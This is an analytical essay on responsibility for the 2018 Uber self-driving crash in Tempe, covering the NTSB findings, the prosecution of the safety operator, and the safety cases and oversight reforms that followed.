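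Green suspects that the NTSB was following an old convention in air safety, in which the event closest to the crash is the probable cause and anything earlier is a contributing factor. But he points out that the Board did not apply this consistently, since Herzberg's walk into the car's path and the software's failure to predict it were just as close to the impact. He also cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 mishaps that the NTSB had investigated, in which the stated cause was a human being in 26. That pattern could reflect a habit of blaming the person nearest the event, or people may really make the last mistake in most crashes.

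Green argues that even if Vasquez's streaming of a television programme was a choice rather than a lapse, the choice needs explaining. He cites experiments by Large and colleagues (2017), who found that people supervising an automated car spend more and more time on other tasks as they come to trust it, and can become deeply absorbed in them. Vasquez had completed 72 laps of the route without serious trouble (the NTSB counted 73, but Green leaves out the last one, which the crash cut short). On his account, she had learned from those laps that looking away was safe.

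Green's answer shows that streaming on the job was foreseeable, but not that most operators would have done it. If most of them used their phones, replacing Vasquez would have changed little, and Uber bears the most responsibility. If few did, her own decision mattered more. Uber's in-car recordings could have shown how common phone use was if anyone had reviewed them systematically.

Green also argues that Vasquez had no reason to expect trouble without a warning. He treats the car as Level 3, and Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies it the same way. But Uber had not told its operators to wait for the takeover request that a Level 3 car gives, so although the missing alarm was a design flaw, it was a weak excuse for Vasquez to look down.

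His boldest claim, that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome, goes too far. He argues that few people supervising such a car would have reacted in time even with their eyes on the road, but the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The driver also did not need to stop completely to save Herzberg. Police calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace. A bored but watchful operator might still have hit her, but would have had a real chance of missing her.

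### "Predictable and avoidable"

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, voted for the ranking and added his own statement on 25 November 2019. He refused to call the crash an accident, because accidents are unforeseeable and this one was "predictable and avoidable". He wrote that only the exact time and place could not have been predicted.

Landsberg then went through the people and organizations that could have prevented the crash. Vasquez knew the phone rule and broke it. Herzberg crossed a divided road in the dark, and he defended mentioning this because everyone bears some responsibility for their own safety. Uber had cameras that nobody was monitoring. NHTSA had issued only advice, and he told it to put safety before technology. He said automation complacency had also affected Uber's managers, who removed the second operator because the tests seemed to be going well.

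Landsberg's reasoning supports a different ranking of responsibility from the one he voted for. If predictability makes an accident someone's failure, most of the failure was Uber's. Vasquez could judge the risk only from her own trips, while Uber had records from 40 cars, a list of operators it had caught with phones, and access to decades of research on monitoring. A company with 254 operators can be nearly certain that one of them will look away at a dangerous moment, even if it cannot predict which one.

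One reasonable defense of Landsberg's vote is that several people can each be fully responsible for the same death, and that Uber's foresight does not lessen Vasquez's duty. But that is a reason not to rank the causes at all.

### An organisational failure

Carl Macrae, who studies risk in organisations, asked how so many safeguards failed together rather than who was most to blame. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), he analysed 48 public documents, including NTSB files, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism. He labelled each failure they described and grouped the labels into five sources of risk.

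Structural risks come from the way parts of a system depend on one another. In Tempe, the software mislabelled the pedestrian, so it predicted the wrong path and recognised the emergency late, which triggered the delay in braking. Organisational risks include missing expertise and weak supervision, and technological risks include immature software. Macrae uses the term epistemic for risks that arose because the company did not learn what it needed to know. For example, Uber's operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, but their reports do not seem to have prompted a concerted effort to improve how the software handled jaywalking. Cultural risks come from what the company rewarded and ignored.

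The cultural evidence adds most to the NTSB's account because it suggests motives. The NTSB described the braking delay and the single operator largely as responses to technical problems and new equipment. Macrae draws on press reports that Uber was trying to increase the number of miles its cars drove themselves, a public measure of progress, and hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. Managers reportedly feared that a new chief executive would close the division. In November 2017 they reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers had removed the car's ability to brake in emergencies. Staff who thought the cars were unsafe had no authority to halt the tests, though staff at other developers reportedly did.

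Much of this comes from journalists' interviews with current and former employees, some of whom may have had grievances, and Macrae identifies it as reported. He also calls his framework provisional because it rests on one case. A researcher who looks for organisational causes after a crash will usually find some, and companies with similar pressures but no fatal crash attract far less scrutiny. Still, the NTSB independently established that Uber had no safety plan, lacked oversight and had removed the second operator. Only the explanation of why Uber accepted those gaps depends on the press reports.

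Macrae's account makes Uber look worse as an organisation, but it also makes individual guilt harder to establish. If many decisions combined to cause a death, each manager can truthfully say that their own decision would have been harmless without the others.

### The moral crumple zone

The operator was at risk of becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compared the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had limited power to prevent, and this protects the technology in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

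Elish developed the idea from older disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had mostly supervised automation failed to recover from a stall. News reports focused on the pilots.

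Elish opened her article with the Tempe crash and found the same pattern in its coverage. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could face charges. She thought it reasonable to ask whether anyone should have had the operator's job at all, given how badly people take over from automation in an emergency.

Vasquez fits Elish's idea imperfectly. The Three Mile Island operators lacked information and the Air France pilots were confused by the information they had, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes. She had more control over the car than they had over their machines, but almost no control over the test programme, since she could not bring back the second operator or switch on the Volvo's braking system. The technology also escapes criticism in Elish's description, whereas the NTSB published the software's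 faults in detail.

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard of it, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. She also wrote about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, although she expected perceptions to influence liability. In the Uber case, the idea describes the criminal proceedings better than the NTSB's investigation.

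### Whether the state could have prevented it

Arizona's share of the responsibility depends on what a stricter state would have done. The NTSB recommended that developers apply for permission and submit a plan for managing operator inattention, which experts would review. If Arizona had required this in 2017, Uber would have had to explain how one person could watch the road for a whole shift.

A review of documents might still have missed the problem, because Uber could truthfully have described a three-week training course, a ban on phones and a camera in every car. To find the problem, reviewers would have had to ask how often anyone watched the recordings, and then check the answer. Arizona's inaction therefore contributed less directly than Uber's, and its place in the NTSB's last tier seems about right. It is harder to see why the NTSB left out NHTSA, which had more expertise than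 any state and had urged the states not to make its guidance compulsory.

A spokesman for Ducey said the state would review the recommendations, and NHTSA said it would do the same. The state and federal governments faced little legal risk, because Arizona law gives public bodies immunity for decisions on fundamental policy, and federal law similarly protects agencies' policy choices.

### Settlement and civil claims

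Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter in March 2018, less than two weeks after the crash. The terms remain undisclosed (Marchant, 2020). An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, so Uber would have struggled to escape a civil claim by blaming Vasquez and had good reason to settle before investigators produced more evidence.

Herzberg's relatives also brought claims against the city of Tempe. The brick pattern on the median looked like a path to the place where she crossed. A road's design is also easier to challenge in court than a governor's decision to welcome the self-driving industry.

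Because of the settlement, no jury compared Uber's fault with Vasquez's or Herzberg's. The case also set no precedent in the strict sense, since a private settlement produces no ruling for later courts to follow. The law firm Phillips Law nevertheless says in *Who Is Liable When a Self-Driving Car Causes a Crash in Arizona* that the case established "several important precedents", including that a company can face civil liability for failures in its design.

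### Why Uber faced no charge

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. They passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019).

Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk replied in a letter dated 4 March 2019 that, after reviewing the evidence, she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (WAMC, *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*, 2019). The letter gave little reasoning for this conclusion. Polk did want police to investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*, 2019). She recommended an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's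 seat would have seen that night.

Arizona's criminal code may explain why a case against Uber would have been difficult. A company can be guilty of a felony if it fails to perform a specific duty the law imposes on it, or if its directors or a senior manager take part in the criminal conduct, authorise it or "recklessly" tolerate it. An ordinary employee's crime is not enough to make the company guilty of a felony like negligent homicide.

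The first route was barely available because Arizona had imposed almost no specific duties on companies testing with an operator aboard. The state's weak rules therefore helped protect Uber both before and after the crash.

The second route required evidence about particular senior people, and prosecutors had some. Robbie Miller's email had warned the head of ATG about poorly trained operators five days before the crash, and Uber had kept half of the operators it caught using phones. But the company could point to its training, its written ban and the nine people it had dismissed. Prosecutors would have needed to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a senior manager knew of and consciously disregarded a serious risk, and that this caused the death despite Vasquez's own conduct.

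Stamp thinks Uber's conduct met the standard. She argues that Arizona's legislators and courts have consistently supported criminal penalties for culpable corporations, which makes it harder to attribute Polk's decision not to charge Uber to a gap in the law. Her strongest argument is that Polk decided eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. A prosecutor who waited would have had a much fuller record of what managers had neglected, though it is uncertain whether that record would have persuaded a jury. Federal prosecutors later charged another self-driving company, Cruise, over a false report about a crash rather than the crash itself.

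### The case against Vasquez

With Uber cleared, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict and took the case back. In September 2020 its prosecutors announced that a grand jury had indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In Arizona this means causing a death by failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The failure must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take, so an ordinary lapse of attention does not qualify.

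Vasquez pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers argued that she had been doing what Uber told her to. According to Green, she said she had been using Slack, a workplace messaging app, to communicate with Uber's base. Police and the NTSB concluded that she was watching television. A trial would have tested those accounts and let her lawyers question Uber's managers in public about why she was alone in the car.

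Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, so the case never went to trial. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. The endangerment offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

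Endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike negligent homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so the plea avoided the dispute over whether an attentive operator could have stopped. But recklessness is more blameworthy than negligence, because it involves knowing about a risk and disregarding it. In return for a lighter sentence, Vasquez formally admitted to disregarding a known risk. Defendants accept such bargains for many reasons, so the plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking that night.

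Green argues that prosecuting people for foreseeable errors does nothing for public safety. One counterargument is that an operator who might go to prison has more reason to watch the road. But the threat of dismissal had limited effect at Uber because supervisors seldom checked on operators. Prosecution after a death has the same weakness, and it gives a company no reason to check more often.

### Who answers for an automated car now

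In March 2021, while Vasquez was awaiting trial, Ducey signed House Bill 2813, which turned much of his executive order into Arizona law. When a car drives with no human driver, the law treats the automated driving system as the driver under traffic rules, and police can cite the company. This settles who is responsible when an empty robotaxi runs a red light, but it does much less to settle responsibility for a test car with a paid operator, whom a prosecutor could still charge.

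Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. A regulator can fine the company behind the feature or withdraw its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold or falsify safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies. Arizona prosecutors had no specific legal duties of this kind to enforce in 2018.

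The British immunity would not have protected Vasquez, though, because it covers only vehicles the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely. Uber's unfinished car would not have qualified. The safety driver in a British trial remains responsible for the vehicle. The government has said it aims to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

American juries have begun to divide the blame. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla's Autopilot was engaged, but it is only a driver-assistance system, so McGee was legally the driver throughout. The case is therefore at best a partial guide to cases involving automated driving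 systems.

A federal jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla on 1 August 2025, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. They awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury thus blamed the distracted driver most, much as the NTSB had done in Tempe, but still held the company liable for a large sum. Criminal courts cannot divide guilt by percentage in this way.

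Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, and the company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that a company should not be punished when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the verdict would require carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

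## The case that companies learned to test more carefully

Uber rebuilt much of its test programme after the crash, although no court or federal agency told it how to change its testing. In June 2021 Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB chairman who had blamed Uber's safety culture two years earlier, said its self-driving division, ATG, had raised the safety bar "not only for the company but for the entire industry". Aurora, which had by then bought ATG, published the interview (Aurora, 2021). Sumwalt's claim about the company is easier to support than his claim about the industry.

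### What Uber changed before driving again

Uber stopped self-driving tests on public roads for nine months after the crash. The NTSB dates the first new tests to 20 December 2018. Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* dates the return to July, when people began driving the cars manually in Pittsburgh. Before resuming self-driving tests, ATG reviewed its own procedures and paid for an outside review.

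| | March 2018 | From December 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test route | 11.2-mile loop in Tempe, up to 45 mph | 1-mile loop in Pittsburgh, up to 25 mph |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Driving time | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Checks on attention | Recordings that supervisors rarely watched | A camera that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds |
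| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off while the ADS was driving | On |
| Software's response to an emergency | One-second delay, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | Immediate braking, even if only to soften an impact |
| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Predicting a pedestrian's path | Past positions lost when the label changed; no allowance for jaywalking | Past positions kept; jaywalking a possible goal |
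| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A separate safety department |

The right-hand column lists a fix for nearly every failing that investigators found at Uber. Some of the fixes cast doubt on the reasons Uber had given for its earlier choices. Uber had said it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking because of technical conflicts. Once it wanted both systems on, its engineers took less than nine months to move their own radars to another frequency and work out with Volvo when each system should take priority.

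Uber shortened its action suppression delay in stages, checking the effects before removing it entirely. It had introduced the delay to limit false alarms, and it told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in them after the change. But it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. At 45 mph the car has to judge hazards from much further away, where mistakes are more likely, so the result does not show that Uber could have safely removed the delay in Tempe.

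The lower speed may have protected pedestrians as much as any of the software changes. If the 0.71 g cap on braking stayed in place, a car obeying the new limits would need about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph.

Uber also changed the operator's job. One person now sat in the driver's seat and only watched the road, while a second logged events on the tablet and helped watch the road. Uber renamed both "mission specialists," gave them at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before they operated a test car, and recertified them every year. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. On the crash trip, the chime would presumably have sounded during Vasquez's first lap, when she looked at the console for 26.5 seconds.

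The new safety department was independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Its head had extensive experience in safety management, and the leader of its operational safety team came from aviation. Any ATG employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing, though staff at some rival developers reportedly had the stronger power to stop the cars themselves. The change gave people like Robbie Miller, whose warning email had gone to seven executives and lawyers, a regular way to warn the company.

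The NTSB thought these organisational changes could bring the most long-term benefit, though it wrote only that they and the new checks on operators began to address what had gone wrong. The best evidence that Uber took the changes seriously is how much they delayed its plans. According to the press reports Macrae collected, the company had hoped to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018. In November 2019 it was still testing on the one-mile loop at 25 mph.

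### Uber's replay of the crash

Uber's ATG also tested whether its new software would have saved Elaine Herzberg. It ran the September 2018 version in a simulation of the Tempe crash that reproduced the surroundings and her known positions. In the simulation, the software identified her as a pedestrian when the car was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the road, began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and stopped the car in time.

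With 4 seconds left, the car would have been about 80 metres from her and would have needed less than half that distance to stop, so small errors in the simulated brakes would not have changed the result. The result does depend on the software recognising her that early, and the old version never recognised her at all.

ATG ran the simulation itself. Its engineers had studied this crash for months and changed the software to address its causes, so they were testing it on a case they already knew. A harder test would have used street scenes the engineers had not seen and counted how often the software both braked unnecessarily and missed a pedestrian. The NTSB's report contains no such results.

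It is easier to accept without a simulation that the change to the tracking history improves safety, because keeping the history helps with any ambiguous object, whether it is a person with a bicycle or a mattress falling off a truck.

### From a safety report to a safety case

On 2 November 2018, before it resumed testing, Uber published a safety self-assessment, which NHTSA had never required. A safety specialist's blog review, *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), welcomed Uber's statement that it was working on a safety case. But the reviewer could not see how Uber planned to prove its cars safe, other than by driving them until failures became rare enough. The reviewer added that many other developers had the same problem.

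Uber tried to fill that gap on 16 July 2019, when it published its Safety Case Framework. It is uncertain how much of this the crash prompted, because Uber had already asked RAND (2018), a research organisation, for help measuring safety in the summer of 2017, before the crash. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, Beuse and Lieu (2023) distinguish the framework, which outlines what a developer must show, from the safety case itself, which gathers the evidence for a particular vehicle and use.

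Uber started from one claim, that its "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". It then divided that claim among five principles, which Steve Kenner, its director of product safety engineering, had presented at a government workshop the month before. As Kenner (2019), in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, listed them, a vehicle or its maker should be:

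- proficient, which means that the car drives well when everything works
- fail-safe, so that it stays safe when a part breaks
- continuously improving, because the company finds and fixes problems
- resilient against misuse, attack and events nobody can avoid
- trustworthy in the eyes of the public and government.

Each principle breaks down into narrower and narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, using a method called Goal Structuring Notation. In Uber's numbering, "G" stands for a goal and the digits give its place in the tree.

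One branch concerns hackers. It begins with the fourth principle, resilience, and includes goal G4.3, "Potential harm from cyber intrusion is appropriately mitigated". Goal G4.3.4.2, two levels down, is "Over the air updates minimise duration of cyber vulnerabilities", which means Uber should be able to fix a security hole quickly by sending new software to its cars remotely.

Uber published the goal but no evidence for it. If a researcher found a flaw that would let an outsider send false commands to the brakes, Uber might support G4.3.4.2 with a log showing that the repair had reached all of its cars within a day. It might add test results showing that a car whose update was interrupted would not drive itself. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls this kind of evidence product evidence. Process evidence would show that Uber had produced those results properly.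 For instance, an audit might confirm that someone outside the update team had checked the log.

If the evidence holds up, it supports G4.3.4.2, which helps to support G4.3, and so on up to the top. A reader can also trace which claims are undermined if the log turns out to be wrong, which a list of miles driven doesn't allow. Nat Beuse, a former NHTSA official who became Uber's head of safety and later Aurora's, compared the alternative to climbing a mountain without knowing its height, according to Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021).

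Uber hoped the whole industry would use the framework. Quartz reported that anyone could borrow and modify it while Uber kept a master copy. Under Uber's plan, regulators could eventually set benchmarks, such as an acceptable failure rate, and companies would certify their own compliance. Quartz drew a comparison with two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which had recently killed 346 people after the aviation regulator apparently relied too heavily on Boeing's own certification.

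### Goals without evidence

Safety engineers on a professional mailing list discussed the framework within a week. Martyn Thomas, a British specialist in safety-critical software, made the sharpest criticism. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, wrote that the framework did not come close to addressing the hard questions of how safe is safe enough and what evidence would prove it. Uber had published goals, and he wanted it to take one of the hardest, such as cybersecurity, and work it out in enough detail to show what it would do and why that would be sufficient. He also asked why Uber was not starting from the methods that Airbus, Siemens and Boeing already used.

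Bruce Hunter partly defended Uber in the same thread, replying that the framework was "only meant to be the first layers" and that it was good that the company had made it public (Hunter, 2019). Because the argument was public, he could also point out a weakness in its cybersecurity branch. A software update can endanger a car as much as the intrusion it is meant to prevent, so G4.3.4.2 needs an additional claim that updates themselves are safe. The two claims may conflict, because the fastest repair is the one that engineers have tested least.

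Hunter answers the complaint that the framework was unfinished, which Uber admitted. One of its executives, Noah Zych, called the framework "imperfect" at the launch. Hunter answers Thomas's question about how safe is safe enough less fully. "Acceptably safe" and "appropriately mitigated" can mean almost anything until someone sets a threshold, and adding more layers of claims does not set one. Hunter himself regretted that Uber had not completed and agreed a safety case before its road trials began, and said that other industries would not have let it start without one.

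This section's argument depends on the difference between publishing a safety framework and verifying its claims. A small team can publish a framework without testing any part of a car. Verification means producing the logs, trials and audits that support the framework's claims, and stopping the cars if the results are bad. Uber's changes to its test cars count largely as verification because they altered what the vehicles and operators did on the road, and its framework was a plan for more verification.

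### The recommendation to Uber

In its one recommendation to Uber, H-19-52, the NTSB asked ATG to finish setting up a safety management system (SMS) for its tests. The person leading the work had done the same for a previous employer. In May 2019 the company told investigators that it would need four to five years, finishing by about 2024.

Uber sold ATG to Aurora in January 2021, so Aurora inherited the task. The records conflict on when the NTSB closed the recommendation. The NTSB's summary of its automation work gives the date as 26 April 2024. But Aurora described the recommendation as recently closed in the June 2021 interview it published, in which Sumwalt explained the decision. A 2021 closure therefore looks more likely, and the NTSB's page may have the wrong year.

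The Board graded the response "Exceeds Recommended Action". Sumwalt said only five other highway recommendations had received this grade since 2010, and he credited ATG with building its own SMS and promoting SMSs to the rest of the industry.

How much the closure shows depends on its date. If the NTSB closed the recommendation in 2021, Uber's plan was only about two years into a schedule of at least four. A month after the interview, Aurora's *Self Driving and SMS* (2021) still described the company as "building" its SMS, though it may have been merging ATG's system with its own. If the closure came in 2024, the planned time had passed, but Uber's test programme had ended three years earlier and the NTSB was judging a different company.

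On either date, closure means the Board was satisfied with the company's response. The NTSB has no power to inspect a developer regularly, so it depends heavily on what the company tells it. Its investigators knew ATG's failings in detail, and the rare grade suggests they saw more than a promise. But the closure came with no public figures on, for example, how often operators still looked at their phones, and without such figures outsiders can't tell whether the system worked.

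Aurora has at least described how its SMS is supposed to operate. In *Testimony of Nat Beuse*, Beuse (2022) told a House subcommittee that the chief executive was personally accountable for safe operations and that a Safety Review Board made decisions about risk. Employees could report concerns without fear of retaliation, and Aurora said it posted the reports and their status on its intranet for all staff. If Miller had sent his warning through such a system, his colleagues could have seen how the company responded.

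### Test operators at other companies

Several other developers paused testing within days, most of them briefly. Toyota suspended its self-driving tests on American public roads, saying the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. The chipmaker Nvidia also stopped, and nuTonomy halted its cars in Boston at the city's request but resumed within weeks. Toyota and Nvidia resumed later, while Waymo and General Motors' Cruise kept driving throughout. A short pause might let a company check its safeguards, but it might equally be a way to wait for news coverage to fade.

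The more lasting response was guidance that companies wrote together. In 2019 SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) to agree on good practice before self-driving cars became common. Uber joined that August, according to AVSC's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium Welcomes Uber ATG as First New Member* (2019). In November, the month of the NTSB's report, the consortium published its first best practice, on how to select, train and oversee the operators of test vehicles. The operator had failed in Tempe, and Uber's greatest weakness had been its oversight of operators. In 2021 the consortium was preparing a report to encourage developers to assess their safety management.

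SAE also revised J3018, its guidance for testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads, in 2019 and again in December 2020. The guidance covers the training and management of test operators, among other matters. SAE published the first version in 2015, so Uber already had some written advice on running road tests when it put a single operator in each car. This is a reason not to expect too much from better advice.

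Beuse told Congress that the US Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance listed three technical standards for developers to consider, and that its 2021 plan listed 20, with more than a dozen others on the way. Many of these standards have nothing to do with the Tempe crash. By this rough measure, a developer that wants to test carefully can find far more guidance than in 2018, but the count does not show how many developers follow the standards. Companies have to follow the AVSC's practices or J3018 only if a law or contract requires it, and nobody publishes regular checks of whether they do.

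### UL 4600

UL 4600 requires more of a developer. UL, an American standards organisation, published it in April 2020 as a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. The developer must build a safety case and update it as the vehicle and its surroundings change. The case must cover a long list of hazards and topics, unless the developer can explain why one does not apply. Someone independent of the development team must assess the safety case, though that person may work for the same company.

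UL 4600's stated purpose, as quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), is to provide "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case". It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a track test, so two developers could both follow it and choose very different levels of acceptable risk. This flexibility suits a technology whose designs vary so much, but it also leaves each developer to answer Thomas's question about how safe is safe enough.

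The Tempe programme might have gone better under UL 4600. Uber would have had to state that a lone operator would notice hazards the software missed, and support that claim with evidence, most obviously from the recordings made in its cars. An assessor would also have had reason to ask what would happen if the operator and the software failed at the same time.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, write that safety cases have become a best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 appeared. They work for Edge Case Research, a company that assesses such systems, and so could be expected to favour the method, but the spread of published frameworks gives their claim some support. UL 4600 remains voluntary in the United States, and a company can say it uses safety cases without following the standard or letting an outsider read the evidence.

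### Aurora's trucks

Aurora provides the best test of whether any of this survived in practice. In August 2021 it published a Safety Case Framework with the same top-level claim and five principles that Uber had used. The company extended the framework to trucks and planned separate safety cases for different vehicles, roads and stages of testing. One claim is "Access to vehicles and vehicle keys are restricted to qualified vehicle operators". Aurora explained that this claim applies while operators are aboard, and that other claims replace it once the truck drives without one.

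Beuse said in February 2022 that Aurora was the only operating self-driving company to share such a framework publicly. Since then, the trucking company Gatik has described how it assesses its safety case, and Waymo has published its method for building one and the criteria it uses to decide whether a system is ready.

Aurora shared only an outline of its framework. The version that Aurora (2023) put online shows the top four levels of claims. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* notes that Aurora designed this version for outside readers and provides no evidence for the claims. Aurora had written that "a claim without evidence is baseless", and when the framework first came out, it said it was still developing the evidence. One example claim was that "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". Aurora said that test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments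 might support such claims.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep the evidence private. It would include software and security details that rivals or attackers could use, and it might run to many thousands of pages that few outsiders could judge. But a company could let an independent assessor read all of it and publish the assessor's conclusions. Without that, an outsider can check whether Aurora has thought of a hazard, but not whether it has dealt with it.

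Aurora did make its driverless launch depend on the private part of its safety case. Aurora (2024) promised not to launch driverless trucks until it had closed the safety case for its Dallas–Houston route, meaning it had enough evidence for every relevant claim. It said the case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024. That autumn it postponed the launch from the end of the year to April 2025, and it made its first driverless commercial trips that spring.

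This is stronger evidence of changed practice than the framework, because the company delayed a launch that investors were waiting for and said publicly what had to be finished first. The percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aurora calculated it and the claims are unlikely to matter equally. The missing 3% might have concerned paperwork or how the truck responds to a pedestrian on the motorway. After the launch, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) again organised its account of the trucks around the five principles that Kenner had presented for Uber in 2019.

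### What Uber asks of its partners

Uber no longer develops self-driving cars, but it offers rides and deliveries in vehicles that other companies build and run. It first published safety guidelines for these partners in 2022. The December 2025 update, *Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers on the Uber Platform* (Uber, 2025), includes much of what ATG lacked in 2018. Its section on the partner's organisation is arranged around the four parts of a safety management system that the NTSB named in recommendation H-19-52. Another section covers the people who supervise the vehicles from inside or remotely.

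A new partner goes through three phases. In the planning phase, it describes the service and writes a Safety Plan. The plan covers where the vehicles will operate, the partner's approach to safety, compliance with laws and standards, response to incidents, and the safety figures it will report. In the second phase, the partner demonstrates the vehicles to Uber on site and completes the plan. If Uber accepts the partner, the operational phase begins, with periodic safety reviews and monthly reports on collisions, traffic citations, complaints and other measures.

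Uber encourages partners to build a full safety case but does not require one. It says a complete, well-supported case would typically give it the information it wants about a partner's safety approach, and that a partner can summarise the case in its plan. Uber also expects developers to show how their test results support their broader claims, a link that Thomas found missing from Uber's own framework in 2019.

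This is a much more serious way to decide who may put a self-driving car on the road than ATG's reliance on company values and a phone ban. A partner that had never considered what its operators might do on a long shift would probably struggle to complete the plan. Monthly figures could also reveal a pattern like the frequent damage Miller complained about, if the partner reports it.

Uber says, though, that it evaluates whether a submission is credible "without verifying assumptions and artifacts" behind it, and without verifying that the vehicle is safe, because partners know their own operations and Uber does not have the same access to them. It therefore asks each partner to certify that its vehicles are safe enough for public roads, and leaves responsibility for that judgement with the partner. A developer that supervised its operators as loosely as ATG did could still pass by submitting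 a well-written plan.

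## The case that public oversight changed little

Uber's self-driving division, ATG, did most of what the NTSB asked of it. The NTSB addressed its other five recommendations to NHTSA, the state of Arizona and the association of state motor vehicle departments. These concerned what someone outside the company should check before a test car goes on the road. By mid-2026, NHTSA and Arizona had adopted none of the four addressed to them.

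Since the Tempe death, crash reporting has become compulsory and some states have tightened their rules. But neither federal law nor Arizona's today requires the check that was missing in Tempe, in which someone outside the company reads the test plan and asks how the company will keep its operators watching the road.

### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for replies within 90 days. The US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, must reply to the NTSB in writing but does not have to follow its recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research group.

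| Number | Recipient | Request | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Make every company that tests an ADS on public roads file a safety self-assessment | Declined in March 2020; still open |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how each company monitors its operators | Declined in March 2020; still open |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Make developers apply to test, with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | No reply on record by March 2023; still open |
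| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No reply on record by March 2023; still open |
| H-19-51 | Association of state motor vehicle departments | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona | Closed as acceptable on 15 December 2020 |

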